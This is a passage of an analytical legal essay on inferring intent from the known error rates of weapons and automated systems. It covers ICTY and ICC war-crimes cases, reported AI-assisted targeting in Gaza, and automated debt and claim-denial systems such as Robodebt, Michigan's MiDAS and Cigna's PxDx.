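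Because the directive provides compensation, not punishment, a person suing under it doesn't have to show what the manufacturer wanted or knew. It covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so an honest claimant whose payment the insurer froze would need another law.

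## International criminal law: weapon error, casualty limits and AI-assisted targeting

A commander can be convicted of attacking civilians only if he had a guilty state of mind, whereas a carmaker may have to pay for a badly chosen braking delay even if nobody there wanted or foresaw a crash. Few commanders admit to a guilty state of mind, so international judges have had to decide what they can infer about it from the known error of a weapon the commander ordered used. Their rulings are the closest precedents for the targeting software that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, where anonymous officers have described a threshold, an error rate and a limit on civilian deaths.

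### How much intent a war crime requires

The International Criminal Court (ICC) starts from Article 30 of the Rome Statute. The article covers purpose and also awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is close to knowledge.

For several years ICC judges disagreed about whether Article 30 also covers dolus eventualis, the acceptance of a foreseen risk. In 2007 the judges who sent the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to trial thought it did. In 2009 a different panel in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba thought it did not, because Article 30 refers to a result that "will" occur, not one that may. The appeals judges took the stricter view in 2014, when they upheld Lubanga's conviction and described the standard as virtual certainty.

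The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, used a broader test than the ICC. It convicted people of "wilfully" making civilians the object of an attack. The judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić said that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network. Another panel, in *Strugar*, left open whether anything less than direct intent would be enough. At the ICC, the prosecutor must show that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. A commander who knowingly ran a serious risk of hitting civilians could therefore be guilty under the ICTY's test but not under the ICC's.

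Two shootings during the siege of Sarajevo, both considered in the trial of General Stanislav Galić, illustrate the ICTY's approach. Mejra Jusović was carrying wood at about six in the morning when a bullet hit her. The judges couldn't be sure there was enough light to see that she was a civilian. But there were no soldiers nearby, so most of them thought the shooter should have checked before firing, and found reckless disregard. Witness L, another civilian, was shot near a checkpoint in an area full of troops. The judges had a doubt in that case because the shooter could reasonably have mistaken the victim for an enemy soldier.

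An attacker who mistakes a civilian for a fighter isn't automatically guilty, even if the civilian dies. His guilt depends on what he knew and whether his belief was reasonable, which is also the main issue when software identifies the target.

### Rockets that could not hit their targets

In May 1995 Serb separatists in Croatia fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the capital, on two successive days, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The separatists' president, Milan Martić, said publicly that he had given the order. ICTY judges considered the attacks twice, under very different standards of proof.

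The earlier decision dates from March 1996, when Martić was still at large. Rule 61 of the tribunal's procedure allowed judges to review the evidence in his absence and issue an international arrest warrant. They needed only reasonable grounds to believe the charges. According to the ICTY press release *The Tribunal issues an international arrest warrant against Milan Martic* (1996), the judges concluded from the rocket's accuracy and striking force that its use was "not designed to hit military targets but to terrorise the civilians of Zagreb". This was a finding of purpose, but only the prosecutor presented evidence at the hearing.

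The trial judgment followed in 2007. The ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*, a Red Cross teaching page that also reprints parts of the later judgments, gives the technical findings. The Orkan is an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres, and Martić's forces fired it from 47 to 51 kilometres away. At that distance it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Each rocket scattered 288 small bombs over about two hectares, and each bomb released 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres.

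This weapon was poorly suited to hitting a building. A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 314 hectares. If a rocket aimed at the defence ministry was equally likely to land anywhere in that circle, its bombs had less than a 1 percent chance of covering the ministry. They would almost certainly hit streets and homes in the middle of Zagreb instead.

The separatist army had reported firing at the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. Of these, it hit only the airport, where one small bomb landed in a car park. The judges held that the presence of military targets in Zagreb was irrelevant because the rocket couldn't hit them from that range. They inferred from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully made the civilian population the object of the attack. By the second day he could not have doubted those effects, because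 the first day's casualties had been widely reported. The appeals judges upheld these findings in 2008.

The 2007 inference is more modest than the one from 1996. Because "wilfully" can include recklessness, the trial judges didn't need to find that Martić was trying to spread terror. A commander with no better weapon might have fired the same rocket in the hope of destroying the ministry. He would probably have been guilty too, even though he wasn't trying to spread terror.

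Martić's own statements are better evidence of purpose. The ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007) recounts that he had considered attacking Zagreb since 1992. In 1994 he told the American ambassador, in effect, that hitting civilian targets there was one way to answer a Croatian attack. After the rockets fell, he called them retaliation and spoke of further attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead. The judges used this evidence mainly to prove that he gave the order, but it also suggests that hitting the ministry was at most a secondary aim.

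Martić's lawyers also pointed out that his forces had another rocket system. The appeals judges rightly thought this irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. It could still matter for intent in another case, because a commander's decision to fire an inaccurate weapon is harder to explain when an accurate one is available.

### Home-made mortars

Judges had drawn a similar inference in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, but it failed on appeal. In July 1993 Croat forces attacked Stari Vitez, a mainly Muslim part of Vitez, with home-made mortars called "baby bombs", which flew too irregularly to be aimed properly. In 2000 the trial judges inferred from the choice of weapon that the attackers had wanted to harm Muslim civilians. The Case Matrix Network still lists that passage of the trial judgment as an example of how to prove intent.

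In 2004 the ICTY's appeals judges reversed the finding. Many Bosnian soldiers were holding Stari Vitez, and the fighting was fierce. The soldiers held such a narrow area that fire aimed at them could easily damage houses. A witness said that civilians were sheltering in basements and that only a few had suffered light injuries. The trial judges had also been inconsistent, because they had not held Blaškić responsible for the use of the same kind of bomb in an attack on another village. Nobody had known of baby bombs as a means of attack before that day, so he could not have been aware of the risk that his side would use them against civilians. The appeals judges also found no proof that he had ordered anyone to do so.

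The baby bomb case differs fairly clearly from Zagreb. Both weapons were inaccurate, but soldiers were close to the baby bombs' impact points, which gave the attackers a plausible military reason for firing them. Blaškić also had no earlier results to learn from, whereas Martić had widespread television reports of the first day's casualties.

One part of the Blaškić judgment helps prosecutors. The appeals judges held that a person who orders something, aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out, "has to be regarded as accepting that crime". Because they inferred acceptance from awareness, a prosecutor doesn't have to examine the commander's attitude the way German judges examined that of the Berlin street racers. But the substantial likelihood must be of a crime, and an accidental civilian death often isn't one. The change of standard helped Blaškić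 himself. The appeals judges reversed most of his convictions and cut his sentence from 45 years to nine, according to *Blaskic Sentence Slashed*, a news report from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting.

Inaccurate weapons did count against another general, Dragomir Milošević, whose troops shelled Sarajevo with modified air bombs. IWPR reported that the trial judges said he was "playing with the lives" of the city's civilians, and that the appeals judges confirmed his guilt for ordering the shelling. Blaškić's case depended on a single day's use of a new weapon, but Milošević commanded a campaign, and a commander who keeps using a weapon after seeing where it lands can't easily say that its inaccuracy surprised him.

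### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

The judges in the Zagreb case knew roughly how far an Orkan rocket could miss its target. The convictions in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, were overturned because the trial judges had not established the margin of error of the weapons used.

In August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina region from Martić's separatists. Gotovina commanded the southern part. On 2 August he ordered his artillery to support the advance by striking command posts, communications centres and firing positions, and by "putting the towns" of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". At least 900 shells and rockets fell on Knin in a day and a half. The prosecution argued that he had shelled whole towns to drive out the Serbs. His chief of artillery, Marko Rajčić, said the order meant shelling previously identified military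 targets inside the towns.

To decide between these readings, the trial judges compared where shells had landed with the positions of known military targets. They needed to know how far a shell might land from its target by accident. According to the appeal judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Mladen Markač* (2012), they had evidence from three witnesses on this question.

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error described |
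|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range and 5 m sideways, plus 18 to 60 m for each outside factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70 to 75 m in distance and 15 m along the axis |
| Andrew Leslie, UN officer with artillery experience | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 m is acceptable for a first shot |

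The trial judges chose a margin of error of 200 metres and assumed that any shell landing within that distance of a military target had been aimed at it. They counted any shell that landed further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In 2011 they convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. They sentenced Mladen Markač, a police commander, to 18 years.

No witness had mentioned 200 metres, and the judges didn't explain how they arrived at it. The figure falls between two totals that can be calculated from Konings's evidence. He named four outside factors (muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density). If each added its full 60 metres in the same direction as the gun's own 55, the total would be 295 metres. If they varied independently, the usual way of combining them would give about 132. But Konings was describing a different gun at 14.5 kilometres,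 and he said that errors grow with distance. The guns shelling Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away. The rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns, but neither Konings nor Rajčić said by how much. The trial judges nevertheless applied 200 metres to both weapons and all four towns, including Obrovac, where they had made no finding about which weapons the army used or how far away they were.

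The appeals judges found that the trial judges had neither linked the 200-metre standard to the evidence nor given reasons for it. They then acquitted both men by three votes to two. The majority held that without an established range of error, they couldn't rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. Shells might have landed across Knin because the error was larger than 200 metres, or because the military targets were scattered too. The gunners might also have been firing at moving targets, since separatist tanks and trucks had passed the UN compound and a shell had hit a police car.

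Voudouri's teaching case, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, reprints further alternative explanations from the defence, including negligence, faulty ammunition and unidentified military targets. Gotovina's lawyers also pointed out that under Leslie's 400-metre margin, only 13 of the identified impacts would have been too far from a target. The prosecution didn't dispute that count.

The rest of the evidence then failed too, because the trial judges had interpreted it in light of the impacts. They had rejected Rajčić's reading of the order because so many shells had landed far from military targets. Some artillery reports suggested that units had fired in the general direction of towns, but the reports were incomplete and partly in code. At a planning meeting on the island of Brioni, Gotovina had said that if ordered to strike Knin, "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few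 hours". The majority thought he might have been describing what his guns could do, not what he intended.

### The two dissents

Judge Carmel Agius agreed that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt 200 metres but thought the majority had drawn the wrong conclusion. The court still had the witnesses' evidence about accuracy, and the largest error any of them gave was 400 metres, for a first shot. Shells had landed about 450 metres from the nearest target near Knin's hospital and about 700 metres away near its cemetery. At least 50 had landed between 300 and 700 metres from any target. In his view, the majority was raising the margin of error without limit, and nobody could then prove an indiscriminate attack from where the shells fell.

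He also found the majority's explanations of the impacts contradictory. The majority had to assume that Croatian gunners could hit a moving vehicle, to account for the police car, and that they could miss buildings by hundreds of metres, to account for the other impacts, although they had the coordinates in advance.

Judge Fausto Pocar added that the 200-metre standard had favoured Gotovina, because every shell that landed within that distance of a military target counted as lawful, including any that the gunners had aimed at a house next to a barracks.

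Agius's argument about the evidence is stronger than the majority's. The majority accepted that there were no moving targets in Benkovac, Gračac or Obrovac, so only error could excuse the misses there, and some shells in Benkovac and Gračac landed 700 to 800 metres from the nearest target. Even if the margin of error is unknown, it can't excuse a miss of any distance. But that doesn't mean the convictions should have stood. A misread coordinate or a bad shell can explain a few long misses, and 13 impacts out of well over a thousand shells is a small number from which to infer a plan to expel a population.

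More detailed records might have settled the question. A wrong estimate of the wind pushes a group of shells in roughly the same direction, so the misses should cluster on one side of the target, while shells fired at a town in general should land all over it. To tell aiming errors from indiscriminate fire, the judges would have needed to know which gun fired each shell, when, and at what target.

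Comparing this case with Martić's shows that a weapon's greater inaccuracy makes any particular miss easier to excuse but makes it harder to excuse firing the weapon at a town. The Gotovina prosecution relied mostly on the misses. In a footnote, the majority expressly took no position on whether using weapons with a given range of error in a particular setting would be lawful, so the argument against firing an inaccurate weapon at a town remains available.

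### What officers have said about Lavender

Targeting software makes mistakes about who someone is, rather than where a shell lands. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack.

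According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand, found that about 90 percent were correct, and then allowed units to rely on the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Superiors pressed the staff for more targets, and on days when the staff ran out, they lowered the threshold. When commanders defined a militant more broadly, the system began to include police and civil defence workers.

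The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and far more for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported similar findings from a much wider range of sources, including dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike.

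The Israeli army denies much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify each target. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In response to the New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

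The six officers' accounts are worth taking seriously because they agree, particularly when the officers describe their own conduct unflatteringly. But nobody can cross-examine an anonymous source, and each officer may know only how one unit worked in one month. A judge would want the sample check itself, the thresholds with their dates, and a record of how long analysts spent on each file. In Gotovina's case, the judges refused to rely on artillery reports alone.

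### Mistakes about who is a fighter

If the account is accurate and each of 100 strikes had an independent 10 percent chance of targeting the wrong man, the chance of no mistakes would be about 1 in 38,000. A commander who had read the sample check would be practically certain that the army would attack some civilians by mistake.

The commander may not have satisfied Article 30 of the Rome Statute, because the crime concerns the object of each attack. He thought each man on the list was about 90 percent likely to be a militant, and wanted to kill him for that reason. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it means that the accused lacked the required mental state. An ICC prosecutor would have to argue that approving the whole list, knowing that a tenth of the names were wrong, amounted to directing attacks at the civilians on it. That argument might succeed, but judges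 would have to treat thousands of decisions as one.

The ICTY's test would be easier to meet, because reckless attackers can be guilty under it. When in doubt, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian. At trial, though, the prosecution must prove that the victim was a civilian and that a reasonable person couldn't have believed otherwise. It is hard to say whether 90 percent is enough for a reasonable belief. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that governments and developers have not agreed how much error to tolerate in autonomous weapons. Like the Gotovina trial judges, a court would have no accepted figure to apply and might invent one.

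The reported checks are probably better evidence than the 10 percent figure. Most men in Gaza are civilians, so confirming that a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake but do almost nothing to catch the kind of mistake that Lavender made. An army that relied on its analysts to correct the software would have given them a check that could do so. This resembles the shooting of Mejra Jusović, where the shooter was at fault for not finding out.

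The moving threshold is also hard to defend. An army may have good reasons to change its threshold, such as better intelligence, but a shortage of targets doesn't make any remaining man more likely to be a militant. If officers lowered the threshold because they had run out of targets, it no longer reflected a judgment on those days about how sure they needed to be. Because a lower threshold adds the least certain cases, the error rate among the people it added was probably well above the 10 percent average.

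If the accounts are right, the evidence points to recklessness about who the targets were, which is a serious charge under the ICTY's test but an uncertain one at the ICC. It does not show that anyone wanted to kill civilians. Lowering the threshold restored the number of targets, and the officers would presumably have preferred a list of only militants.

### Who answers for the software's mistakes

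The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that mistakes by autonomous weapons raise no special problem. If a soldier kills a civilian by accident, nobody commits a war crime, and the same should be true when a machine kills one by accident. On this view, the accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when armies use only human soldiers.

Bo replies that the comparison is misleading because armies mostly use AI together with people. Systems such as Lavender propose targets and influence what officers choose. Programmers, data labellers and the officers themselves also affect what the system does, and an error usually comes from a series of these choices. She therefore wants courts to consider the people and machines together, and argues that lawyers need to rethink the main rules on responsibility for war crimes.

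She is right about how the errors arise. The analyst who spends 20 seconds on a file may trust the sample check, and the officer who approved the system after that check may trust the analyst. Each can cite the other as the safeguard. Uber's designers similarly relied on a test driver who was watching her phone.

Under the rule on command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to stop them. That standard is low, close to negligence, but the rule applies only if somebody under him committed a crime. If every analyst made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, however badly he organised the work.

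Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, treats such systems as one source of information among others. He judges the attacker by whether a reasonable commander in the same circumstances would have relied on the software. This test fits existing law better than Bo's proposal and leaves room for mistakes in a fast-moving war. Its weakness is that each decision can look reasonable by itself while the process as a whole predictably kills the wrong people. A court using the test should therefore also apply it to the officers who set the threshold and the time limit, because they were not under fire and could review the results and change both settings.

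### The limit of 20 civilians

The casualty limit raises a different issue from mistaken identity, because it allows the army to kill a militant even when it expects the attack to kill his family or neighbours too. The law of war permits this if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In an international conflict, the Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm will be "clearly excessive".

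An attacker who expects 20 civilian deaths knows about them, and the doctrine of double effect would class them as a foreseen side effect. But under the ICC's official explanation of the crime, he is guilty only if he also judged the harm excessive. This gives a strange advantage to a commander who values civilian lives very little, since he may sincerely think 20 deaths are acceptable to kill one junior fighter. Judges can assess his claim against the information he had, and may not believe him.

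Much depends on how officers used the casualty limit. In some armies, a more senior officer must approve any strike expected to exceed the limit, and the officer in charge still has to weigh each attack below it. A limit of this kind is compatible with the law. But if officers treated a limit of 20 as permission for any strike expected to kill fewer people, whoever the target was, then nobody did the weighing that the law requires. Because the number is the same in both cases, a prosecutor would have to check how many strikes below the limit anyone refused.

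The New York Times also reported an order that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The army dropped the order after two days. Military officials described it as a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Schmitt told the newspaper that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. His concern was reasonable, but the difference matters greatly for intent, because a quota gives officers a reason to look for more civilians to endanger, while a cap gives them a reason to stop. Nothing reported suggests that anyone increased the strikes because too few civilians had died.

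The risk of mistaken identity also affects this calculation. If the target is not a militant, the strike gains nothing and everyone it kills is a civilian. Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill 20 bystanders and is 90 percent sure of the target. Across ten such strikes, he should expect to kill nine militants and 201 civilians, including the one man misidentified as a militant. If his army lowers the threshold for identifying targets and he is only 60 percent sure, he should expect to kill six militants and 204 civilians. The military advantage falls by a third, while civilian deaths hardly change. If the army keeps the same casualty limit after lowering the threshold, it is accepting 34 civilian deaths for each militant killed, up from about 22.

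Even so, a court would need the facts of particular strikes. The trial judges in Gotovina had found it disproportionate to shell places where Martić might be. The appeals judges gave that finding little weight, because the trial judges had not assessed the military advantage concretely or made findings about the damage and casualties. A general rule allowing 20 deaths would not establish the military advantage, damage or casualties of a particular strike either.

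The ICC's warrants show how much harder it is to prove individual attacks than a general policy. In November 2024 its judges issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, mainly over the allegation that they had used starvation as a method of warfare. On attacks against civilians, the judges said the prosecutor's material allowed them to make findings about only two incidents. They applied the reasonable grounds standard, as the judges in the Zagreb case did in 1996, and a conviction would require much stronger proof. Israel rejects the allegations and says the court has no jurisdiction.

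### Inferring an intent to destroy a group

Some lawyers have cited the bombing of Gaza as evidence of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. Wanting to kill particular civilians or accepting their deaths is not enough.

Governments seldom announce genocidal intent, so courts usually have to infer it. In 2015, in a case between Croatia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, held that judges can infer it from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. California jurors apply nearly the same rule to circumstantial evidence. This standard is very hard to meet with a threshold or a casualty limit. An army that wanted to kill as many militants as possible, as fast as possible, and cared little about the civilians around them, might choose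 every setting that +972 described. That would be a terrible way to fight a war, but it is a reasonable alternative explanation, so the settings alone can't prove genocide.

Such settings could still contribute to a larger case. In September 2025 a commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It relied on officials' statements and on a wide range of conduct, including the siege, starvation and attacks on health care. Israel rejected the report. The commission's finding doesn't bind the International Court of Justice (ICJ), where South Africa brought a case against Israel in December 2023. In January 2024 the ICJ ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, without deciding whether any had occurred. Israel, which denies the accusation, didn't have to file its written defence until 2026.

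Several governments want the ICJ to apply its test for proving purpose less strictly. In The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, six states, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, urged it not to make purpose so difficult to infer that a finding of genocide becomes almost impossible.

Others would change what has to be proved. In 1999 the American law professor Alexander Greenawalt argued that a person who joins a campaign against a group should be guilty of genocide if he knows that the campaign's goal or obvious effect is to destroy the group, at least in part. Otherwise a subordinate who carries out mass killings can escape conviction for genocide by saying that he only wanted a promotion. Ireland made a related argument when it intervened in South Africa's case at the ICJ in 2025. It said that genocide doesn't require destruction to be the perpetrator's purpose if he knows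 that it is the natural and probable result of his actions and continues anyway.

The ICTY dealt differently with a subordinate like Greenawalt's. Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, knew that others intended to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica and let them use his troops. In 2004 the appeals judges decided that he had not shared their intent, so they convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead of committing it. That solution seems better, since it punishes knowledge without treating it as purpose. But it works only if somebody else had the intent, which is the point in dispute in a case against a whole government.

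A knowledge standard would make settings much more important, because they are good evidence of what people knew. But the perpetrator would still have to know that a substantial part of the group would be destroyed. An officer who read that a tenth of Lavender's targets were wrong, and approved the list, knew that some civilians would die. He would have had to know much more about the rest of the war to foresee the destruction of a substantial part of the group.

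## Output targets and removed safeguards in government and insurance systems

The officers who described Lavender said that they had about 20 seconds to check each target and that their superiors wanted more targets. Welfare agencies and health insurers have worked under similar pressures, and much more of their record is public because people can sue them.

An error rate doesn't show why an operator puts up with the errors. Suppose two insurers each wrongly freeze 200 honest claims. The first gives its investigators an hour for each file and is trying to hire more of them. The second gives them 30 seconds, expects 280 freezes a month, and has just removed the button that releases a payment early. The second insurer has much more to explain, though a backlog, a tight budget or incompetence might account for some of its choices.

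### How Robodebt calculated debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The department divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person couldn't show that the reported income was right, the department demanded money back.

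Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job paying $2,000 a fortnight, and she earns $26,000 by the end of the tax year in June. Averaging that over the year gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. The average also understates her pay from January onwards, but that doesn't offset the earlier error because she was no longer claiming benefits.

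For years, the department had used tax data only to decide which files to review. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the officers used averaging only when those inquiries failed. Robodebt applied it to anyone who did not respond, without an officer looking for other evidence first. By late 2016 the department was contacting about 20,000 people a week, some of whom needed payslips from as far back as 2010.

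Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million of that, according to The New Daily (2023).

### A savings target that depended on averaging

The Robodebt scheme was part of a package of measures that was supposed to save $1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later found that taking the officers who telephoned employers out of the process was critical to the predicted savings, according to Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

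In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received internal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. Early the next year its officials told Human Services that the scheme would need new legislation. On 27 February 2015 Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, assured them that the revised proposal would not use averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the paper going to Cabinet ministers and added a statement that income would be assessed as before. Ministers approved the scheme a month later.

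Withnell told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had believed averaging had been dropped, except as a last resort after a full manual investigation. The Commission called this a lie, partly because the savings figures assumed that the software would average automatically whenever somebody failed to respond. Withnell agreed that removing this step would have made the scheme much more expensive. If he was telling the truth, the department had asked ministers to approve a plan with no method and no valid costing. The Commission concluded that he "knew and intended" all along that automatic averaging would be central.

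The output target is sound evidence here, because someone who keeps a target while claiming to have dropped the only method that could meet it has probably kept the method too. But this proves only that Withnell intended the department to use averaging. The Commission did not find that he also wanted it to charge people money they did not owe.

### What the inquiries found

By the end of 2016 the press was also reporting inaccurate debts and doubts about whether the scheme was lawful. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, told ANU Reporter that when he noticed the averaging problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that". The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it worked, and resumed it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found in April that it complied with the law. The department stopped relying on averaging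 only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the scheme were unlawful.

In its July 2023 report, the royal commission condemned how far public servants had gone to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings" and found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that Scott Morrison, Australia's social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why his department had dropped its legal objection. The commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body.

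In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled the other department's officials, and Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It reasoned that he was dealing with 51 budget proposals from his portfolio and was entitled to rely on his department's assurance that the scheme needed no new law.

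The Commission also accepted that two of Withnell's colleagues honestly saw no difference in principle between the old practice of averaging as a last resort and automatic averaging. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. So even with the formula, the costings and thousands of documents, investigators thought they needed Withnell's own words to prove his state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

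### Organisational purpose or a "stuff-up"

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, applies her theory of systems intentionality to Robodebt and reaches the harsher conclusion that the government, as an organisation, knew the scheme would produce false debts, whatever individual ministers understood. People on welfare obviously often have irregular incomes, so averaging those incomes was bound to produce false debts. The government also left the formula unchanged until the scheme ended, which makes it hard for it to call the debts an accident.

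She then looks at the features around the formula. Recipients had to disprove debts with records that nobody had told them to keep. The government added penalties, took money from tax refunds, and abolished the six-year limit on recovering old debts. It never appealed when people won at the first level of the appeals tribunal. Because the tribunal published only its appeal decisions, other recipients did not hear of those wins. Bant argues that the scheme could raise significant revenue only if many people were unable or unwilling to dispute false debts. She concludes that the scheme was seriously reckless and arguably had a "predatory purpose".

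Ministers and officials called Robodebt a mistake. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that he followed departmental advice that turned out to be wrong. Senior officials told the royal commission that they had not understood the scheme. Justice Murphy, who approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, wrote that given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

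The organisation seems reckless to me, but whether the evidence shows purpose depends on the date. In 2015 the planners could have believed that most mismatches were real overpayments and that averaging was a cheap way to find them. They would presumably have been happy to raise the same money from accurate debts, so the false debts look like a side effect they should have taken far more seriously.

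By 2019 that account is much weaker. When a recipient named Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, the government accepted the income she had originally declared, which wiped out the debt and ended the case without a ruling. It withdrew the debt in the next test case too, while still pursuing other people. This resembles the imagined insurer that released a frozen payment as soon as the claimant hired a lawyer. Governments have ordinary reasons to settle cases they expect to lose, but an agency that drops a debt because its method can't support it has reason to doubt every other debt it calculated the same way.

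The formal consequences for individuals have so far been modest. A public service inquiry found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further $475 million.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In the US, Michigan's unemployment agency had already launched a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers' reports. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter, with the same result as in Australia. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could find fraud without any human involvement, and the claimant owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

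The agency later reviewed its decisions from the first two years.

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had a far lower error rate, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, staff may have handled more of the claimants who had replied. The error rate with human involvement was still 44 percent, which suggests that many of the human checks were poor.

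Fraud requires intent, so the agency was inferring intent from a data mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire. Many claimants no longer received benefits and never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to an online account they had stopped using. Their failure to answer was therefore very weak evidence that they had lied.

The agency had a financial motive, since a state fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. But it had also cut staff and bought an expensive new system meant to do their work. Officials who trusted the software too much would have produced just as many accusations as officials who wanted the penalties. The two groups should have responded differently once claimants started to complain. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after nearly two years and a federal lawsuit. The delay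 looks like serious indifference, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to accuse innocent people.

No court decided what the agency intended. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024.

### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

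Unlike MiDAS, which was openly automatic, the American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign its denials. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which checks a test or treatment against a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't on the list, the system passes the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal records the journalists obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could sign off 50 denials at a time without opening the files.

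At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which would have required more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The company must have known how many doctors it had assigned, so it could hardly have believed that they were reading the files.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for cheap, routine procedures, that it speeds up payment, and that it runs after patients have been treated. That may be a good defence of the denials, because if a test is plainly not covered for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who studies the file for ten minutes will probably reach the same answer as a list. But it doesn't support the claim that a doctor decided. The review time is evidence of who made the decision, and only weak evidence of whether the decision was correct or whether Cigna wanted to deny valid claims.

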